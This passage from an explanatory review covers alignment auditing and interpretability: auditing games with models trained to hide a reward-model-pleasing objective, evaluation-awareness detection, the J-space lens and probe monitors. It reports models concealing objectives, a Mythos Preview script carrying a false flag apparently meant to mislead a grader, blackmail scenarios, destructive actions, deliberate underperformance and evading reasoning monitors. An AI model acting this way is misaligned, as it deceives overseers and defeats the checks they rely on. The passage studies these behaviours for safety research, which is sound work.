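The two groups differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of building a network. But an estimate based on the built networks alone would have underestimated the errors in the pretrained models. When the test used activations from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit usually lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

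Geng and colleagues traced many of the misrankings to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the components the circuit keeps. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals gave the better circuit the higher score. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, which made it more likely that one would work by chance, but they counted a repair only if it also worked on new prompts.

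### A model with a secret objective

In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can study it. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave human teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of the model's training. It was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

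Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the game to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Single agents won 13 per cent of the time. They tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Bricken and colleagues had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

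Those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but not with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the first SAE may have been a complicated way to search for incriminating data. Such a tool would be of little use if a flaw had no clear source in the data.

### The game with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in 2026 to see whether NLAs could reveal the objective without access to the training data. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that left out the invented documents. To win, the auditor had to do more than list the model's habits; it had to establish that the model knew these habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

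Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they had an NLA, and less than 3 per cent when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found "known reward model biases" or a similar phrase in the NLA's descriptions.

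NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately. The SAE gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model for their NLA because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used in their general evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

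The NLA also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a way of drawing out what the model knows. It helps the auditor, but the result is weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the objective, because the NLA could have drawn part of its account from its own weights.

Auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. The researchers could pick out the correct reports because they knew the answer. An auditor looking for a flaw that arose naturally might get a similar mixture of right and wrong reports without knowing which were right.

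### Interpretability tools against questioning

A single game provides evidence about only one flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which explicitly penalised earlier confessions.

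An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
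| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the techniques in the second to fourth rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without it, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so much of their success came from the variety of prompts.

The five interpretability tools, which included SAEs, activation oracles and steering, did worse than the best questioning tools. The interpretability tools helped most on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the average by almost four percentage points.

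The results varied by behaviour. With one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two questioning tools. With a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no interpretability tool helped, but having the model write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the training method.

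A tool can find relevant information and still score low. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering, by contrast, often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

Questioning a model isn't always the best method. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

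AuditBench also can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator is told to find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included harmless models in a blind test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, and there were only three of them. An audit with a 37 per cent chance of catching each saboteur would catch all three about one time in twenty.

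### Models that predict their own runs

For some questions, researchers can generate as many known answers as they like by running the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such answers to train explainers, models that describe what happens inside a target model. A model "explains itself" in this work when a separately trained copy of it explains the unchanged original.

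In the patching task, the target completed a factual statement, such as "Paris is the capital of", by choosing from a short list. The explainer received the prompt, an activation from another prompt, and the place where the researchers would insert it. It had to predict whether the target's answer would change and what the answer would be. In the other prediction task, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

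These are the percentages of predictions that were completely right when Qwen3-8B was the target:

| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

When Llama was the target, Llama explained it better than Qwen did, scoring 48.6 to 41.7 per cent on patching and 63.8 to 56.7 per cent on hints, so Qwen was not simply the better explainer. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself more accurately than other models can explain it.

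The results support the claim about accuracy, but it is less clear that the advantage comes from access to internals. When the researchers withheld the patched activation, Qwen's score for predicting its own patching results fell only to 59.9 per cent, still higher than Llama's score with the activation. Qwen could therefore make most of its correct predictions from the prompt and the location of the patch. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen could often predict correctly by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, which requires it to behave like the target but not to observe the target's processing.

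A third task asked explainers to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for similarity to existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 and Qwen 70, but the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77, so it seems to be enough here for the explainer's activations to resemble the target's. The existing labels are also a less reliable standard than the results of running the model. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored zero and attributed more than 40 per cent of those scores to poor labels.

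Trained explainers could save time by predicting the results of runs, and researchers can check any important prediction by running the model. But runs can't provide training answers about why a model has a feature or what it intends, so explainers, like activation oracles, can only answer those questions by generalising from the ones they were trained on. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

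### From planted flaws to natural ones

A method's results on planted flaws apply to natural flaws only if the two kinds are alike in the ways that affect the method. For a method that reads activations, the natural flaw must leave a comparable trace in the activations. For a search of the training data, the data must include documents that reveal the flaw. For questioning, the model must not conceal its flaw much better than the test models concealed the planted ones.

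There is some evidence that planted flaws are unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in its activations. An AI agent that could compare activations from before and after the training identified the subject much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. A flaw that develops gradually during general training may leave a fainter trace, and there may be no earlier version of the model without the flaw to compare it with.

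Planted flaws may also be easier to put into words. In Marks and colleagues' game, the model had been trained on documents that named the biases and explained what they had in common, and the NLA's output sometimes explicitly mentioned the Oxford study. The training data might contain no such description of a natural flaw.

AuditBench provides the clearest evidence that the way a flaw arises affects how often audits find it. The same 14 behaviours appeared in every training condition, but the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent in the easiest condition and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 11 per cent if the audit detects 51.3 per cent of flaws, but only to about 16 per cent if it detects 22.2 per cent. Nobody knows which detection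 rate is closer to the rate for natural flaws, or whether that rate lies between the two.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours researchers plant in a model may not represent those of real models, but say that they need a known answer to measure what an audit misses. Anthropic likewise calls the game with the hidden objective a "toy model of misalignment". Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best approximates future models. Such testing can expose a tool that works on only one kind of planted flaw, but it can't show that natural flaws fall within the range tested.

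Researchers sometimes discover the cause of a natural flaw later. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies in the original language. Such cases test a method on flaws that nobody planted, but they yield a success rate only if researchers also count the suspicions that were never confirmed.

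## Interpretability claims in alignment assessments of released models

Anthropic encountered the Russian replies while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Developers publish the results of such audits in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Some of these results are claims about what a model noticed, knew or intended. Nobody deliberately put these states into the model, so there is no known correct answer to check the claims against. The support for a claim depends on which tests the auditors ran and what else they checked.

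### Three findings about Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which early versions of Opus 4.6 switched from English to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The switch to Russian did not depend on the user's mention of vodka. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

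The champagne run shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to switch. The claim that faulty training data caused the behaviour needs other evidence. The researchers predicted the mismatched pairs of prompts and replies before they found them, which is good evidence, but retraining the model without those pairs would be a decisive test. The model may have treated the user as a Russian speaker, as the descriptions suggested, or it may only have learned that certain English prompts come before Russian text. Asking it which public holidays the user probably celebrates could help distinguish these explanations.

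In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and outweighed the features for 92 at the tool's output.

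The graph comes from a different method, so the agreement is some evidence for the account, but a graph only estimates what an edit would do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no run in which they suppressed the features for 91. If their account is right, that edit should make the model report 492 more often. A run without edits could also test the account, using a problem too hard for the model to solve before calling the tool. The model would then have no earlier answer, so it should report what the tool returns.

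The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing supports this interpretation only if the NLA did not miss an earlier plan, and the researchers report no run that tests this interpretation.

The last case concerns a reward that the model never mentioned. The user asked for a random odd number, and the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the line and nearly always gave an even one with it. These runs show that the line changed the answers in this set-up, but the effect varied with the size of the reward and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

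The researchers tested the NLA's account by making the edit from "reward" to "penalty" at the token that closes the code. Odd answers increased more than with a random direction, and every answer was still a number. The activation at that token therefore influences the choice, though Šekrst and Geld leave open whether it is a belief about rewards. The edit did not test two other claims in the descriptions, that the model suspected an alignment test and that it was still weighing odd against even.

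### A misleading flag in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) includes a training transcript in which the model had to write a script without macros, which are named shortcuts for longer pieces of code. The model used a macro anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. The NLA described this variable as a trick to mislead the grader, although nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

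Anyone can read the script and see that the flag is false, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no run that tested whether the model meant to fool a grader. Their follow-up, the experiment with odd numbers, used another model and another task. It shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, which makes it more plausible that the flag was meant to fool a grader, but only by analogy.

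The model wrote the flag before the macro, so the flag may have stated a sincere plan that the rest of the script didn't follow. To test whether it was a sincere plan or a cover, an auditor could have the model write the script several hundred times. A cover should appear mainly in scripts that go on to use a macro, while a sincere plan should appear at least as often in scripts that don't. The auditor could also vary the prompt. If the flag is meant to deceive a grader, it should become rarer when the prompt convincingly explains that nobody will grade the work, and more common when the prompt mentions an automatic check for a declaration.

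Even if both results favoured the trick, training might have rewarded such flags until the model wrote them out of habit, without aiming to mislead anyone. Šekrst and Geld propose that audits record what a description identifies separately from the purpose it gives for the state, and mark the purpose as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention check. They would also have audits report the NLA's error rate on checkable claims and treat it as the minimum error rate for uncheckable ones. Under these rules, the audit would have recorded the trick as a hypothesis.

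### Counting transcripts with signs of evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Auditors usually look for evaluation awareness in what the model writes, but a model could recognise a test and not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such unstated awareness in Opus 4.6:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
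2. The NLA described the activation at each token.
3. Another model graded each description for signs of evaluation awareness.
4. They flagged the transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions showed such signs.

Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations (seven of alignment and nine of capabilities). In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The model said it was being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in only one evaluation. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4 per cent), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rates on ordinary user traffic were also low but not zero.

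The rule in step 4 turns small errors into larger ones. If the method wrongly sees awareness at a token with probability p, and the errors are independent, then

chance of a false flag = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.1 per cent per token would flag 4.9 per cent of transcripts in which the model had no awareness, and a rate of 0.5 per cent would flag 22 per cent. Errors within a transcript probably tend to occur together, which would lower these figures.

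Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4 per cent from coding sessions as roughly the noise level. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate slightly above 5 per cent on an evaluation is not clearly above the noise. The error rate may also be higher on exam questions than in coding sessions, because exam questions produce many descriptions that mention a task's format, and the researchers found it hard to design a grader that could distinguish these from descriptions of a test.

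The method also misses cases. One evaluation simulates a chance to blackmail an engineer, in which the model learns that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In this evaluation, the model stated that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected awareness. Sampling may explain some of the misses, because such a statement takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 20 tokens out of 3,000 showed awareness, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 28 per cent of the time. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't indicate awareness.

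### Anthropic's case and the objection to it

Because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, the researchers changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's rate changed accordingly. For example, they compared evaluations with real use.

Another was steering with the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Adding this difference at every layer raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also reanalysed nine alignment evaluations from the original audit. Six had shown almost no awareness even without steering. In the other three, both the NLA's rate and stated awareness fell steadily as they subtracted more of the difference.

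For the last manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The NLA's rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unstated evaluation awareness, because the rate moved as predicted even where stated awareness was near zero. They claim only that the rate and unstated awareness move in the same direction. They recommend using the rate only for comparisons, since a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

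They also explain why they prefer NLAs to asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test. The question might lead the model to combine clues it had not connected while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. An NLA receives a single activation and no question, and its training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains.

The manipulations could have failed, so their success is evidence that the NLA's mentions of tests track something about the situation. The steering result is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the direction at the layer the NLA reads as well as at the others. An increase in mentions of tests may therefore show only that the NLA can detect a direction they had just added. The decrease when they subtracted the direction is better evidence that unsteered activations contain something similar.

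Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that none of the manipulations checks whether this state is a belief about being tested. A state that detects artificial prompts or the format of benchmarks would respond to the manipulations in the same way. The usual advice is to treat an NLA's output as a hypothesis and confirm it by other means, but this doesn't help much here because no other method can access the model's beliefs either.

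The graded examples support this objection. One description that counted as a sign of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark, but a model could recognise that format in a real user's request. In the blackmail evaluation, a description mentioned "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which fits suspicion of the user and suspicion of a test equally well.

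### Runs that would separate the three descriptions

The existing manipulations change several things at once. When Claude rewrote the chemistry question, the benchmark format disappeared, the prompt became less artificial, and a test became less likely. Distinguishing the three descriptions requires conversations in which these properties come apart. The table gives the NLA rate that each description predicts:

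| Conversation | Belief in being tested | Detection of artificial prompts | Recognition of benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes a multiple-choice homework question into a long, natural conversation | Low | Low | High |
| A user asks for help with an openly invented, far-fetched story | Low | High | Low |
| An ordinary request follows a credible notice that this session is a safety test | High | Low | Low |
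| The same request follows a notice that another system is undergoing a safety test | Low | Low | Low |

The last row controls for the word "test", because the NLA may just be describing the topic of conversation, as it seems to have done in the two coding sessions about designing evaluations.

High rates in more than one of the first three rows would suggest that the activations contain several of these states, which seems likely. The difference between the average activations in the last two rows would give a direction for "this session is a test" that doesn't depend on format or artificiality. Researchers could measure how active this direction is in the original 16 evaluations, then subtract it there and observe the model's behaviour as well as the NLA's descriptions. If the state is a belief that guides behaviour, subtracting this direction should make the model act more as it does in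 real use, and subtracting a direction for benchmark format should have less effect.

Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness in Mythos and studied whether the model's behaviour changed. Such a run can refute the claim that good behaviour in a test doesn't depend on the suppressed state. This may be all an auditor needs, since the practical worry is about behaviour, but it wouldn't settle whether the state should be called a "belief".

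### Reading and swapping words in the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read single words from Claude's activations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a model would become more likely to say, now or later, if an activation changed slightly. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to an activation affect the final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the lens scores every word in the vocabulary by

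word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where h is the activation, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix with which the model turns its final activation into scores. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one of them.

Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

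Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two words in the activation:

new activation = h + V(c′ − c)

Here V contains the directions for "spider" and "ant", c is the amount of each in h, and c′ is those two amounts swapped. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

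Swapping the two animals took effect earlier in the model than swapping the two answers, which supports the claim that the model works out the animal first. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contains a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They computed an average activation for each hidden step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, but on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space part at its normal value. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space.

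When the researchers swapped the model's "Spanish" direction for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. This refutes the claim that everything the model does with a passage's language depends on the swapped direction.

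For a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from giving its answer. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The lens also provides evidence about evaluation awareness. In some alignment tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This goes further than the NLA study's manipulations because the outcome is the model's behaviour. The words are as consistent with the model detecting an artificial scenario as with it believing that it is being tested.

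Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises another doubt in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of replies that Anthropic invited. Removing the directions may only stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and what a model writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, since the unedited model never resorted to blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. A control could block the same words in the output without changing the activations. If harmful behaviour rises just as much, the ablation had its effect by changing what the model wrote.

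### From a working memory to a global workspace

The larger claim in the paper's title draws on global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several of the functions of a global workspace, such as reporting and flexible reasoning. They don't claim that language models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

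Broadcasting can be tested by swapping directions. If many processes read the same direction, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. In most failures, the original word was weak in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

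Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. Brains sustain conscious information through feedback loops, which a single run of a transformer lacks. In people, information also enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model an image at increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. Anthropic has since found that ambiguous evidence stays ambiguous in early layers but becomes all-or-none in the J-space, though the company still considers the question open.

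Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of AI consciousness, distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for it strong. The second is that these representations form a single, unified stream. The strongest is that the stream works as the theory describes, with separate modules that all receive the same information. They aren't convinced of the two stronger claims. The lens selects directions for their influence on what the model says, so their wide influence isn't surprising and could come from unrelated mechanisms. Finding attention heads that carry most of the J-space would be better evidence for a single stream.

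More runs could therefore provide evidence for or against most of the workspace claim. On subjective experience, however, Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain, while Dehaene and Naccache expect the question to disappear once science explains how the brain processes conscious information. Neither commentary describes a run that would settle it.

Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting part of the work. Nanda's team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, although the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with a hidden factual step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. These prompts therefore don't show that Qwen works out the step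 separately, perhaps because pairs like France and Paris have closely related directions. Nanda expects the lens to help generate hypotheses in audits, but to be less useful for confirming them.

### Awareness in later system cards

More recent system cards make similar claims. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Logs can show the actions. The claim about awareness requires at least that the model's activations distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones.

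A state that tracks danger could look the same, because forbidden actions are often dangerous. To separate the two, an auditor could have the model delete the same files with and without the owner's permission. A state that tracks transgression should be much stronger without permission, while one that tracks danger should hardly change. The auditor could then strengthen the state during a run to see whether this makes the model stop. If it does, the state can restrain the model, but the runs would not show that the state is awareness.

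According to the website Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, about 24 per cent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading in coding environments where the risk of cheating the grader was high, and the model actively exploited it in 6 per cent. These percentages, like the rates for Opus 4.6, depend on how much of each episode the method examines and what it counts as a sign. The summary also reports that the awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance by adding hedges, but not the code itself. This claim is easier to check because researchers can suppress the awareness, have the model repeat the task, and compare the code.

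Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) reports that the model says it thinks it is being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Checking this only requires reading transcripts. But the increase doesn't show that Sonnet 5 recognises tests more often, because it may just be more likely to say so when it does.

### Probes as monitors

NLAs require too much compute to monitor a model in constant use. They generate about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find them impractical for more than about ten thousand tokens of a single transcript. A probe only computes a weighted sum, so it could check every token and raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

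A claim such as "this probe catches 90 per cent of deceptive replies" is hard to check because, as Smith and colleagues described, there are too few reliably labelled examples of deception. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and use its replies as labelled examples, but the model's activations may differ between a lie told on request and one that serves its own goal.

False alarms are easier to measure than misses. A developer can run a deception probe on ordinary conversations and have people read the ones it flags. Nobody reads the rest, so deceptive replies that the probe misses are not counted. When deception is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are wrong. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million replies, it flags 90 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest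 ones, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is right.

Developers know for certain which transcripts come from tests, but these labels don't show evaluation awareness, which is whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. A probe trained on the labels can succeed by using any difference between tests and real conversations, including their format. It could therefore detect tests very accurately without measuring evaluation awareness at all.

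Some labels can be checked because they describe events. For example, if a probe is meant to predict that an agent will delete files without permission a minute later, anyone with the logs can check whether it did. A developer could use that probe to stop the deletion in time without determining what the model intended.

### Findings of absence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also succeeded when instructed to do badly on tests without getting caught. But OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that Astra may be able to evade monitors mostly on tasks that need little reasoning.

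A single decoded message would refute the claim that Astra never hides its reasoning in this way. Finding none supports the claim only to the extent that the search would have detected such messages. If the auditors search n random transcripts with a method that never misses a hidden message and find none, they can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3/n of all transcripts contain one. If the method detects a hidden message with probability s, the limit rises to about 3/(n · s). For 1,000 such transcripts, the limit is about 0.3 per cent with a perfect method and 1.5 per cent with a method that detects one message in five. Researchers can estimate s by planting codes of their own, but the estimate applies only to codes like those they planted.

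The same problem affects comparisons between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often or, to the extent that the flags relied on the models' written reasoning, it may have revealed less there. If a monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

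Evaluation awareness adds to the uncertainty, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised this concern about Astra's alignment results. Six days after releasing the card, OpenAI revised it to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Interpretability findings that something is absent have the same weakness. Six of the nine alignment evaluations in the Opus 4.6 audit showed almost no sign of awareness, stated or unstated. But in the blackmail evaluation, the NLA often failed to detect awareness that the model had stated, so its failure to detect awareness in other evaluations is weak evidence that there was none. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers measured how often the NLA misses stated awareness and allowed for at least as high a miss rate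 in the other evaluations.

New evidence about behaviour can weaken a reassuring assessment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The claims by grade

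The grades in this table depend on how far a run could test each claim, whether or not anyone has carried it out.

| Claim | Evidence reported | What remains open | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 did not need the word "vodka" to reply in Russian | The researchers changed the word and ran the model again | Which other cues mattered | Plain run |
| A line of code about rewards changed Opus 4.6's answers from odd to even | Runs with and without the line | Whether this happens in less fragile set-ups | Plain run |
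| The activation at the end of that line influences the choice | Steering with an edited description | Whether the state is a belief about rewards | Edited run |
| Opus 4.6 relied on its own earlier answer and not on the tool's | NLA descriptions and an attribution graph | Whether suppressing the earlier answer changes the report | Edited run |
| Claude models work out "spider" before they answer "8" | Swaps of J-space directions | Whether other routes to the answer exist | Edited run |
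| Mythos Preview wrote a false flag to fool a grader | NLA descriptions | Whether the flag depends on a grader, and whether it was meant to mislead | Partly refutable |
| Opus 4.6 silently believes that it is in a test | Three manipulations that moved the NLA's rate | Whether the state tracks artificial prompts or benchmark format instead | Partly refutable |
| Mythos 5 is aware that its destructive actions are transgressive | Interpretability analyses | Whether the state amounts to awareness | Partly refutable |
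| The J-space is a global workspace | Swaps and ablations | Whether it forms a unified stream that serves separate modules | Partly refutable |
| Astra does not hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text | OpenAI saw no evidence of it | Codes that the search could not detect | Partly refutable |
| Faulty training data caused the replies in the wrong language | The researchers found the faulty data | Whether a model trained without it behaves differently | No known run |

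## Counts of how often published claims exceed their tests

The table above grades eleven claims about particular models, so it can't show how often claims in the wider literature exceed their tests. Two position papers from 2026 tried to count this. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the experiments behind them. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for the assumptions that would justify the conclusions.

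### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. They illustrate it with refusal:

- **Association:** Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? A successful probe shows only a correlation, since an earlier layer could cause both the activation and the refusal.
- **Intervention:** Does editing the activations change how often the model refuses? Pearl writes this as p(refusal | do(activation = new value)), where "do" means that the experimenter set the value.
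- **Counterfactual:** On one particular prompt, a jailbreak got the model to comply. What change to the activations would have made it refuse?

Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself establish a claim on a higher one.

### The 186-claim study

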